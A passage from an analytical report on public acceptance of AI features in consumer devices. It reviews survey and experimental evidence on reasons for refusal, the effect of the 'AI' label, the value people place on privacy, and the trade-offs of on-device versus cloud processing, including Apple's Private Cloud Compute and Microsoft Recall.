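TechRadar reports that several of the older reasons became less common over the year. The changes it gives seem to be relative, so "down 24%" for philosophical opposition would mean a fall from about 13% to 10%. Future had added at least four answers to the list, and some people may have chosen those instead of the old ones, as probably happened with price in CNET's survey. Privacy stayed at 32% despite the additions.

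### Refusal and misunderstanding

Pew's survey gives more support than Circana's 15% to the AI executives who blame refusal on a lack of understanding. In it, 29% of non-users called not knowing how to use chatbots a major reason for not using them, and another 26% called it a minor one, so a majority said it played some part. CNET's 2025 survey also supports the executives' view, since one in five phone owners could not use the AI features on their own phones.

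Much of the difference between 15% and 29% may come from who was asked. Circana asked for reasons only from people who knew of AI in devices. Pew asked everyone who did not use chatbots, including people who had never heard of them and so could hardly know how to use them. Those people were 13% of all adults, or about a quarter of the non-users, assuming none of them used a chatbot.

Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025 for *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025). Of the 373 who had not used a chatbot in the past year, they classed 40.5% as either not knowing chatbots existed or being unable to use them. The other 59.5% had chosen not to use chatbots, out of preference or because they saw no use for them.

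Both groups then said what would make them adopt a chatbot. Among people with knowledge barriers, 70.2% wanted help understanding and using chatbots, so better instructions could bring in many of them. Only 12.6% of this group said they had no interest in future use, compared with 31.9% of deliberate non-users. Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability.

The Italian percentages are less reliable than Pew's. Savoldi and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, newspapers and messaging apps, and encouraged them to pass the survey on. Graduates made up 69% of the sample, compared with about 15% of the Italian population. Less-educated people were less likely to use chatbots, so the researchers argue that the results understate the gaps in skill among Italians generally. The true share with knowledge barriers could well be above 40.5%. Italy ranks 23rd of the 27 EU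 countries for basic digital skills, so the share may be lower in countries where people are more used to digital technology.

Even so, not knowing how to use AI does not appear to be the main obstacle in either country. In Pew's survey, about twice as many non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason as cited not knowing how to use chatbots. Most non-users (67%) also thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next 12 months. About a fifth thought it at least somewhat likely, and 12% were unsure.

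The executives' claim also assumes that people who accept AI understand it better, but a Rutgers University survey casts doubt on that. In July 2026, researchers asked 5,154 US adults whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an average score of 48%, about what guessing would give on a true-or-false test. People who used AI every day scored 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics. If daily users know no more than everyone else, ignorance alone cannot explain why others refuse AI. However, the test covered AI in general, so a person could fail it and still know exactly what a phone's translation tool does.

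Some people in Britain limit their use of AI even though they are able to use it. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues surveyed 2,055 adults in June for *AI: the growing UK pushback* (2026) and concluded that rejection was "not simply due to lack of skills". In all, 42% deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). Generation Z, the youngest adults, were overwhelmingly confident that they could use AI, but were more likely than others to limit their use.

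Pew's figures do not support PC Gamer's suggestion that the people who follow AI most closely worry about it most. Among adults who had heard a lot about AI, 39% expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were, if anything, more hopeful, as 20% expected a positive effect, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little.

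### Young adults: more interested, less approving

Interest fell with age in Circana's survey, but Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) suggests that young people do not necessarily approve of AI and that opposition may not fade as they grow older.

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect on society | Expect a positive effect | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
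| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 21% |

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to think AI will harm society. They are also the most pessimistic about its effect on their own lives: 37% expect it to be negative and 20% positive. The share expecting a positive effect on society is between 14% and 18% in every age group, and the main difference is that more of the oldest group are unsure. Pew's margin of error for adults under 30 is 4.3 points, so the 9-point gap between them and people aged 30 to 49 is probably real.

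People can be interested in using AI without approving of it. A student may rely on a chatbot for essays and still think that chatbots are bad for education, or may use one because everyone else on the course does. Circana asked people what they wanted in their own devices, while Pew asked how AI would affect everyone. A person's answer to one question is not a good guide to their answer to the other, even if both are sincere.

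In CNET's surveys, Generation Z also became both more excited about phone AI and more worried about privacy. The share who found phone AI helpful and were excited about it rose from 20% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, the highest of any generation. Over the same period, the share worried about privacy when using AI on a phone rose from 29% to 41%. Among baby boomers, 45% were worried about privacy, so the generations differ less on privacy than on interest in the features.

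In late June 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that concern among young adults had risen again and their excitement had fallen. Today's students may still buy phones, but they may not be happy with the AI in them.

### Acceptance before and after ChatGPT

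Many in the industry hope that people will warm to AI once they have lived with it. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) provide one test of this in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. They surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, about eight months after. A survey company filled quotas for age, sex and language region, then weighted the answers. The researchers told respondents what they meant by AI and gave examples such as Siri and Alexa.

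In both surveys, people rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, including spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, approving a loan and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the share who answered "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%, and the share who answered "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.07% to 10.47%. In 2023, 25.52% wanted humans to decide without any help from AI, up from 18.04% in the earlier survey.

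By 2023 nearly all respondents had heard of ChatGPT, and about 45% had tried it. Greater familiarity had not made the Swiss more accepting, at least in the first few months. But the study cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, because Baumann and colleagues compared the country at two moments, and news coverage and political debate about AI had grown enormously in between. People may have reacted more to what they read about AI than to their own use of it.

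University graduates accepted AI about as readily in 2023 as in 2022, while people with less education became more critical. Age mattered less. People aged 40 to 64 were less accepting than those under 40 in 2022, but by 2023 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Those over 65 did not differ clearly from the youngest group in either year. These surveys therefore did not show the steady fall in interest with age that Circana found, which is another sign that wanting a feature and accepting AI are separate attitudes.

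The study is only indirect evidence about phones and speakers, because the decisions it described could deprive someone of a job, a loan or their freedom. Acceptance was lowest for the decisions with the highest stakes. Someone who would never let software decide whether to release a prisoner might be happy for a phone to translate a call.

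## Experiments on the AI label, price and privacy

Among Circana's opposed consumers, 59% cited privacy and 43% cited price, but those figures don't show how many would change their minds if a phone maker collected less data or charged less. People often misjudge what influences them, and those who mention privacy may differ from others in age, income or experience with technology. Experiments avoid these problems through *random assignment*, in which chance decides who sees which version of a product. Large enough groups will be much alike in every other way, so a sizeable difference in their answers must come from the one thing the researcher changed, such as a word, a price or a data policy.

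### The word "AI" in a product description

The best-known test of the label is Cicek, Gursoy and Lu's *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology* (2025), which first appeared online in 2024. The researchers surveyed more than 1,000 US adults about eight categories of products and services, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the term "artificial intelligence". The group that saw the term said it was less likely to buy the television. The other categories gave the same result.

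Neither the university's release nor the press coverage gives the size of the fall, but the sample size suggests a rough lower limit. Electronic Specifier's *Why does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?* reports six experiments, and Rogelberg (2024), in *Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?*, mentions about 200 participants, presumably in one of them. With 200 people in two equal groups, a difference must reach about 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so the falls that reached significance were probably more than trivial. But small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so the true falls may be smaller than those measured.

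The result also depends on what the other group read, and accounts of this differ. Electronic Specifier reports that the television was "AI-powered" for one group and "new technology" for the other, while Gursoy told Rogelberg that the alternative was "high tech". Both alternatives are favorable descriptions, and if "high tech" makes a television more attractive, "AI-powered" could do worse by comparison without putting anyone off. The comparison is useful to a marketer choosing between the two phrases, but testing whether AI repels buyers would require a group that saw neither. The university's account, in which the other group's description left out the AI term, is closer to that test.

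Cicek and colleagues explain the fall by *emotional trust*, a gut feeling of confidence in a product as distinct from a reasoned judgement that it works. The word "AI" lowered this trust, and people with less trust were less willing to buy. Random assignment supports only the first of these links, because the experiment randomised who saw the word but not how much trust they felt. A person who disliked the television for some other reason might have reported both less trust and less interest in buying it.

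The fall was larger for products that people see as risky, such as cars and tools for diagnosing illness, than for vacuum cleaners or customer service. The university also counts expensive electronics as risky, which would presumably include a new phone or laptop, though neither is listed among the products tested in any of the accounts. Gursoy said that many people also ask why they would need AI in a coffee maker or a refrigerator. This complaint is about usefulness, much like the most common reason in Circana's survey, so a maker could not answer it by earning more trust.

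### Whether the label still puts people off

The marketing executive Lucio Ribeiro predicted that the effect would fade as AI became more common, as Birmingham (2024) reported in *Study*. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly by repeating the television experiment. Newer experiments on related questions have had mixed results.

The clearest contrary result concerns AI that checks whether a company behaves ethically. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 396 people read about a company that gave this job to either an AI or a human. For products with little obvious moral risk, average purchase intention was 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the human. This is a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, which means a random person from the AI group would be keener to buy than a random person from the human group about 62% of the time. The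 AI also did better for products with more obvious moral risk (4.86 against 4.48), and people's existing attitudes to AI did not change the result. But the alternative to the AI was a human inspector, who might be biased or take a bribe, and people shopping for a television don't have that reason to prefer AI.

Some companies market computer mice as "AI-assisted" when the only AI is a button that opens a chatbot. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary office mouse and had them click on targets in three rounds. Before one round, the researchers told the students that machine learning would smooth the cursor's movements. Before another, they said that a sensor under the student's left hand would adjust the mouse to signals such as heart rate. Both claims were false. The students expected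 to do better with the supposed AI, but their speed and accuracy did not change significantly, and neither did their ratings of the workload or the mouse afterwards. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

This is compatible with the television result, since people can expect a product to perform better and still trust it less. Von Felten and colleagues cite an earlier study by Langer and others in which labeling a system "AI" rather than "computer" made it seem more competent, but in some uses also less fair and less trustworthy.

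Electronic Specifier passes on the advice to write "cutting-edge technology" instead of "AI", which could backfire if customers feel misled. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 US adults to imagine a health insurer whose cover turned out worse than they had hoped. The insurer said either that it used AI or that it did not, and participants then learned whether this was true. They judged an insurer that had falsely denied using AI more harshly than one whose denial was true, but falsely claiming to use AI did no more harm to their opinion of the insurer than truthfully claiming it. Leaving "AI" off a box is milder than denying that a product uses it, and people may be especially suspicious of insurers, some of which have been accused of using AI to refuse claims. Still, a company takes a risk if it advertises a product as AI-free when it contains AI.

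So the AI label reduced interest in 2024, at least compared with another flattering term, but its effect on a buyer in late 2026 is unknown. Familiarity with AI alone may not have removed the effect, since the Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues found less acceptance of AI after ChatGPT's release than before.

### Why people who know less about AI may want it more

People who knew less about AI were typically more receptive to it, according to data from several countries and six studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). Four other surveys in the paper found that most people seem to assume that those who understand AI better will want it more, as do the AI executives who blame refusal on ignorance. *AI literacy* here means objective knowledge about AI, and *receptivity* means how interested a person is in having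 AI complete tasks, according to ARF's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*.

Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. When AI paints a picture or writes a heartfelt reply, it seems to do something only a human could. People who know about algorithms and training data can explain how AI does this, while others may feel awe and become keener to use the tool, the researchers wrote in The Next Web (2025). Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was, or in how much they feared its effect on humanity, did not explain the link. The link was strongest for tasks that people associate with human qualities, as the theory predicts.

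The main weakness is that the researchers measured knowledge instead of assigning it at random. People who know a lot about AI may also be older or more sceptical by temperament, or may have tried more products that disappointed them. The finding therefore doesn't show that a course on AI would make someone less interested.

Other evidence complicates it further. Less-educated people used chatbots less in the Italian survey by Savoldi and colleagues, and daily users of AI did about as well as everyone else in the Rutgers test. These results could all be true, because being keen to let AI do something is different from knowing how to ask it. Von Felten's students are also a small counterexample to the idea that technical knowledge makes AI seem less magical. Nearly all of them studied subjects close to science and engineering, yet they expected a mouse to work better because someone had told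 them it contained AI.

Even so, the finding makes it less likely that explaining AI will win over the people who reject it. In the paper's abstract at Bocconi University, Longoni warns that demystifying AI could make it less appealing, and suggests that companies might do better to target consumers who know less about it. However, the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) raises the concern that emphasizing magic could lead buyers to overestimate what AI can do. Buyers with such high expectations will probably be disappointed by features like notification summaries.

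The executives' hope may still be partly justified. Explaining how a language model works might make AI seem less magical, but showing someone that their phone can translate a call to a landlord might reveal a use they had not thought of. Many device features, such as finding a delivery date in an email, also do not seem especially human, so people are less likely to see them as magical in the first place. None of these studies tested such a demonstration on people who reject AI.

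### How a choice experiment puts a price on privacy

People are bad at saying how much they would pay for privacy because they rarely buy it on its own. In a discrete-choice experiment, they choose between whole products, and the researcher estimates the value of each feature from many such choices. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,999 US adults who used AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

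Each person chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans and could also choose neither. The plans varied randomly in monthly price, whether humans reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company used those conversations to train its model, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou asked people to imagine using the plans for tasks they actually gave to AI, some more sensitive than others.

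Zou assumed that each plan has a certain value, or *utility*, to the person choosing:

*U* = *a* × Review + *b* × Training + *c* × Ads + *d* × Price + *e*

Review, Training and Ads are each 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it does not. The coefficients *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* measure how strongly each feature and each extra dollar affect the choice. All four are negative here, since people dislike these features and dislike paying. The last term, *e*, covers everything else that might sway someone. If *V* is the utility of a plan without *e*, the model (a *conditional logit*) gives the chance that a person picks plan A over plan B as

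exp(*V*A) / (exp(*V*A) + exp(*V*B)).

When the two plans have equal value, the chance of choosing either one is 50%. A computer then finds the coefficients that best fit all the choices people made.

A coefficient is hard to interpret by itself because utility has no natural unit, but dividing it by the price coefficient converts it to dollars. Suppose plan A allows human review and costs *m* dollars less than plan B, but is otherwise identical. The difference in value between A and B is *a* − *d* × *m*. A typical user is indifferent when this difference is zero, so *m* = *a* / *d*. This ratio is the discount that would just make up for human review, which is also the most a typical user would pay to avoid it.

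| Feature of the plan | Worth per month | Change in the chance of choosing the plan | Choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | +11.6 points | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points | 16% |
| Price | – | about −1 point per extra dollar | 38% |

Zou rounds the effect of a dollar to 1 point, but 1.04 points fits the results in the table better. Dividing 11.6 by 1.04 gives $11.15, close to the published $11.20, and the values for the other two features are equally close.

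Users would pay nearly four times as much to keep people from reading their conversations as to keep the company from training a model on them, even though training gets more attention in public debate. They would pay $9.45 a month to avoid human review for the least sensitive tasks and $15.24 for the most sensitive. The amount they would pay to avoid training also rose with sensitivity, from $2.42 to $4.35, while the amount they would pay to avoid sponsored answers stayed about the same.

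The dollar amounts are less reliable than the ranking because nobody in the experiment had to pay. Zou describes them as relative valuations, not market prices. In this model, a plan with all three protections would be worth $20.63 a month more than a plan with none, slightly more than the $19.99 that Amazon charges non-Prime customers for the full version of Alexa+. It seems unlikely that many people would pay that much for protections alone. In the same survey, more than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

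Ignorance may partly explain that gap. About 60% did not know whether their assistant used their conversations for training. People who did know had adopted an average of 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats or deleting their history, after adjusting for their level of concern and other differences. Careful people may be more likely to look up the policy, though, so the knowledge itself may not be what led them to use these tools.

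Zou's results are also a poor guide to Circana's opposed consumers. Everyone in the sample already used an AI assistant, and Zou left out the choices in which people took neither plan, so the results would exclude anyone who wants no AI at any price. The participants came from Prolific, an online panel of paid volunteers, although Zou weighted them to resemble American AI users in age and education. Zou works for Profound, a marketing technology firm that may have an interest in how AI companies compete for customers.

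### Paying to avoid a data leak

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, tested privacy choices with small amounts of real money. Their 610 participants could choose a standard basket of products worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth a dollar) or a basket personalised by AI worth 35 coins. To get the personalised basket, they had to share personal data. If the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would use it to charge them 30 coins more in the next stage.

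Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. For comparison, a third of the participants faced no leak. They also shared their age, gender and income and had the same chance of losing 30 coins, but in a lottery. Any difference between them and the others would therefore come from the idea of a leak, not from the money or from having to share data.

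With a 30% risk, the personalised basket was worth an average of 26 coins after an expected loss of 9, compared with 20 for the standard basket. Even at a 50% risk, the personalised basket was worth as much on average as the standard one.

The threat of a data leak put people off personalisation only when they did not know how likely it was. When they knew the exact risk, about half chose personalisation, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When the risk was vague, 56% of those facing the lottery chose it, compared with 42% of those who might leak data about their preferences and 34% of those who might leak their age, gender and income. Device owners almost never know the odds of a leak, because companies do not publish them. A clear statement of the risk might therefore reassure some people more than a vague promise to take privacy seriously.

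The participants then bid up to 30 coins for a label that would guarantee safety in a second round. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Since a person's bid didn't affect the price, nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the label was worth to them. People who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins, or about 35 cents, compared with 13.6 coins among those who hadn't used it. The label could earn a person at most 15 coins, so the users bid too much on average.

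Erlei and colleagues take this as a sign of strong demand for verified privacy, but there are two reasons to doubt this. The middle of the permitted range was 15 coins, so people who didn't know what to bid and picked a number near the middle would have come close to the right answer. People who faced only the lottery also bid about the same amount, which suggests that many were paying to avoid losing money rather than to protect their privacy. Stronger evidence of demand for privacy is that people whose data had actually leaked then raised their bids by about 3 coins, while people who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs.

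Victims of a leak were also more likely than others to use the AI in the second round. The researchers suggest this may reflect habituation or resignation. A simpler explanation is that only people who chose the AI in the first round could suffer a leak, so the victims already liked it.

No product in shops comes with a guarantee this perfect, but weaker assurances may also help. In three studies, *Beyond Black Boxes* found that a simple certification label increased people's trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it. Part of the gain was in emotional trust, which the word "AI" seemed to reduce in the experiments by Cicek and colleagues.

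### No test yet of AI features in phones and laptops

None of these experiments measured how much people would pay for an AI feature in a phone or laptop. No published study seems to have done so, or to have tested the effect of labelling a product "on-device". A choice experiment could do both quite easily by offering phones that differ in price, battery life, AI features and where the processing happens.

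In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults what they would pay, once or monthly, for AI agents to carry out tasks such as booking travel or managing money. People who trusted the agent or expected it to save them money were more willing to hand over a task. Worries about privacy made no difference once the researchers allowed for other factors. The researchers did not vary the price at random, so this was not an experiment on price, and everyone they asked had used AI before.

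The nearest study on data handling is *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025), which asked people in the United States and Germany about a personal assistant app on a smartphone or augmented-reality glasses. The questions varied who would receive the app's data, such as its cloud service, the company's employees or the user's friends. In one version the data stayed on the device, but the question did not mention where the data went, so participants had to infer this. The study therefore could not show what a phone maker would gain by printing "processed on your device" on the box.

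### From intentions to purchases

Most of these experiments measured people's intentions or their choices in an imaginary market. Someone who reads a short description of one television for a researcher will probably notice the word "AI". In a shop, the same person may look mainly at the price and screen size. If every television on the shelf is also advertised as having AI, disliking the word gives a buyer no reason to choose one model over another. The label could then lower interest in every experiment and still have little effect on sales, except among people who keep their old television for longer.

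Stronger evidence would come from randomly changing what real shoppers see and recording what they buy. Lee's *When AI Disclosure Backfires* did this with summaries of customer reviews, tracking the clicks and purchases of 152,634 people between November 2024 and August 2025. Some summaries had a label crediting AI, some had one crediting a human editor, and others had no label. The labels described who wrote the summary, not what was in the product, so the experiment doesn't show whether shoppers avoid products that contain AI. A retailer could find out by running the same kind of test on product descriptions.

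## Whether processing on the device answers the privacy objection

Among the consumers Circana found opposed to AI in their devices, 59% cited privacy. Device makers often respond by processing data on the device. This addresses one way an AI feature can expose someone, but not others, and many features need a larger model than a phone can hold.

### One request by three routes

When someone asks a phone to summarise their unread messages, the phone's software combines the messages with an instruction to form a prompt for a language model. The prompt can go to a model on the phone, to an ordinary cloud server, or to a restricted cloud, whose servers are built so that even their operator cannot read what they process.

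| | Local model | Ordinary cloud server | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | Nothing | The messages, normally linked to an account | The messages, encrypted and without the user's identity |
| Who could read the messages | Anyone who can unlock the phone, and some malware | Those people, plus the company's administrators and anyone who steals their passwords | By design, nobody beyond those who can get into the phone |
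| What remains after one request | Whatever the phone's software stores | Whatever the company stores or logs | By design, nothing on the servers |

Processing messages on the phone adds little risk, because they were already there. The owner can turn off the internet connection to see whether the feature still works. If it does, the phone can do the job alone, though it may still send data once it reconnects.

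When a device sends messages to an ordinary cloud AI service, encryption protects them in transit, but the server has to decrypt them before the model can process them. This matters most for messages with end-to-end encryption, which normally only the sender and the recipient can read. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what can go wrong. Equipment that directs traffic may record thousands of requests while staff fix a fault, and an administrator backing up a failing server may accidentally copy people's messages. A company can promise to keep no data, but outside researchers generally have no way to check. These weaknesses are real, though Apple had reason to emphasize them because it was promoting an alternative.

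With Private Cloud Compute, the phone first checks that the servers have valid certificates and run software listed in a public log. It then encrypts the prompt so that only those servers can decrypt it. The request passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. It also carries a single-use credential that shows it is genuine without identifying the sender. A server decrypts the messages, returns the summary and deletes both. Apple's staff cannot log in to the servers remotely, and the servers have no general-purpose logging. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.

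The security firm Trail of Bits called Apple's design exceptional, but its *PCC* (2024) also points out that the servers still need the messages unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, could not handle large language models. Users therefore rely on Apple's engineering and on the researchers who check it.

Since June 2026, users have also had to rely on more companies. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple kept control of the software and promised the same protections, but planned to phase these in over a summer preview.

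### Why local models are small

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and a conventional model needs all of them in working memory while it runs. The space they take up, in bytes, is

number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Three billion parameters at 4 bits each therefore need 1.5 billion bytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes (GB). Models usually start with 16 bits per parameter. Engineers reduce this by *quantisation*, which rounds each parameter to one of a few levels (16 levels for 4 bits). The rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate.

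| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 1.75 GB |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |

A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs more memory than most flagship phones can give an app, according to *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that flagship phones in 2026 could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits. Apple's local model in 2025 had about 3 billion parameters, and *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025) describes training it to work at 2 bits.

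The model also needs memory for the text it is reading and writing. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a very small model of 0.3 billion parameters, which by the formula should take up 150 MB at 4 bits. The stored model took up 173 MB, and memory use peaked at 228 MB when the model handled a few hundred words on an iPad. A long backlog of messages would need more. The operating system and open apps need memory too, so a phone must have far more than the model alone requires. In *Less Is More*, Oliveira (2026) set a minimum of 8 GB of memory for a model with a 2.6 GB file.

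Oliveira was adding a local model to a word-guessing game for Android. At first the model was supposed to invent whole puzzles, but the small models miscounted letters and ignored formatting instructions. After five days of changes, the app took its words from a prepared list and the model wrote only three short hints, with standard hints as a fallback. This is one developer's experience with one game, but it suggests that local processing can reduce accuracy. A private but unreliable summary might not be much of an improvement for someone who also worries about wrong answers, as many of Pew's non-users of chatbots did.

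Apple has partly worked around the memory limit. In June it announced a local model with 20 billion parameters, which would need 10 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. The phone keeps the whole model in flash storage, alongside photos and apps, and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters into memory for a given request. Flash is too slow to swap parameters for every word, so the model selects parameters when it processes the prompt and changes them only occasionally. The model runs only on Apple's most capable chips.

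Older devices mostly miss out on local AI. Oliveira found that, in May 2026, Google's list of phones on which apps could send their own prompts to its local model, Gemini Nano, included none of its own phones older than the Pixel 9. Allan (2026) reports in *Microsoft might be trimming AI excesses, but make no mistake* that some local AI features in Windows no longer need an NPU if the computer has a fast enough Nvidia graphics chip, which helps people with gaming computers more than people with cheap laptops.

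Local processing also changes who pays. With cloud processing, the company pays for servers and may recover the money through a subscription. Local processing requires the buyer to pay upfront for memory and a newer chip, whether or not they use the features. People who keep an old phone have to use the cloud or go without the features. Circana found that 43% of the consumers who opposed AI in their devices were unwilling to pay more for it, so answering the privacy objection with local processing may make the price objection worse.

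Even the newest iPhones run only some of Apple's AI features entirely on the device. The image generator and the tool for shifting a photograph's perspective both use a model on Private Cloud Compute, so a picture of someone's children may leave the phone for editing.

### An audit of four systems

Chung and Badhe argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) that where the model runs is the wrong thing to focus on. They released the paper in June and have since revised it. They identify six kinds of privacy failure, which the table applies to the request for a message summary.

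| Failure | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Access expansion: the assistant uses data outside its task | It reads the owner's photos as well as the messages |
| Context collapse: information from one part of life affects another | A message from a doctor influences a draft reply to a colleague |
| Inference amplification: the system works out a sensitive fact that nobody stated | It concludes from several appointment reminders that the owner is pregnant |
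| Persistence: data outlasts its original purpose | The summary stays in a search index after the owner deletes the messages |
| Actionable disclosure: the assistant takes an action that reveals something | It includes a private detail in a reply that it sends |
| Governance drift: the rules change after a review | An update starts sending long conversations to a server |

The first five can happen when the model runs on the phone, and the sixth can move a local feature to the cloud.

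Chung and Badhe then audited three systems that process data locally: Apple Foundation Models, the framework through which apps use Apple's local model; Android AICore, the part of Android that runs Gemini Nano; and Microsoft Recall, which keeps a searchable record of what appears on a computer's screen. They also audited Private Cloud Compute, which does not process data locally.

They scored each system from 0 to 3 on five kinds of protection, using only public documents. A 0 required positive evidence that a protection was missing. A 1 meant a broad control or policy, a 2 meant a control designed for the particular feature, and a 3 meant that the company enforced the control and had evidence from tests that it worked. If the documents left an important point open, they marked the score "undetermined".

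| | Apple Foundation Models | Private Cloud Compute | Android AICore | Microsoft Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the data the task needs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping contexts apart and limiting inferences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limiting what the system keeps | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Controlling and disclosing actions and transfers | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
| Accountability and user control | undetermined | 1 | undetermined | 1 |

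No system scored 0 or 3. Private Cloud Compute, which sends data to Apple's servers, has the same scores as Recall, which keeps data on the computer. But Chung and Badhe stress that the scores are not a ranking. For example, Private Cloud Compute scored 2 on retention because Apple specifies that its servers delete a request after answering it, while Recall scored 2 because Microsoft documents what it stores and lets users choose how long to keep it. Apple's score covers only single requests. In longer exchanges, its servers can hold encrypted working data between turns, but they cannot read that data without keys from the user's device.

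The row of undetermined scores matters most to an ordinary user, because it concerns whether people learn where their data is going. Apple lets users export a report of requests already sent to Private Cloud Compute, but this does not show that the phone told them before sending the data. Apple's protections also begin only after the phone has put the request together. If the phone includes 200 messages when 10 would do, Private Cloud Compute protects all 200 but does not remove the 190 that weren't needed.

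Both researchers work for Google, which makes one of the four systems and competes with the makers of the others. The scores show little sign of favouritism. One of the researchers and a Google colleague scored the systems separately and agreed on 19 of 20 items. They differed over AICore's accountability, and the final version uses the stricter answer. But the audit left out Private AI Compute, Google's restricted cloud, so the only restricted cloud it examined was Apple's.

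A bigger limitation is that Chung and Badhe relied on documents and tested no devices. A system may score low because its company explains it badly, or score high even though one of its controls fails in practice. The scores are not evidence that any of these systems has leaked data. Chung and Badhe conclude that local processing settles where a computation happens but not whether the use of the data is justified. That conclusion depends much more on the list of failures than on the scores, and the list is persuasive because most of the failures have nothing to do with a server.

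### Microsoft Recall, where the worry was local storage

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a selling point of its new Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with a powerful NPU. Recall would save a picture of the screen every few seconds, and AI on the computer would analyse the pictures so that the owner could later search for anything they had seen. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) stressed that the pictures stayed on the computer and that Recall used no cloud connection to store or process them.

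Security researchers objected to what Recall stored on the computer. Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted information from Recall's unencrypted database of screenshots, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. An intruder without administrator access could view the screenshots of any user of the PC, and Recall did little to remove sensitive information from them, according to *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*.

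The danger came from the record itself. Malware on an ordinary computer can spy on what the owner does after it is installed, but with Recall it could also see what the owner had already done. The screenshots would also include messages from friends and colleagues who had never agreed to Recall.

On 7 June 2024 Microsoft said Recall would be off unless the owner turned it on. Owners would have to sign in through Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, to see their screenshots, and Microsoft also encrypted the search index. Six days later it withdrew Recall from the launch of the new computers and limited it to volunteer testers. *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), which Microsoft published in September, describes a redesign. Recall now keeps its encryption keys in a protected part of the computer, tries to filter out passwords and card numbers, and lets owners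 remove it. In the same post, Microsoft acknowledged that moving AI processing onto the PC creates its own security problems.

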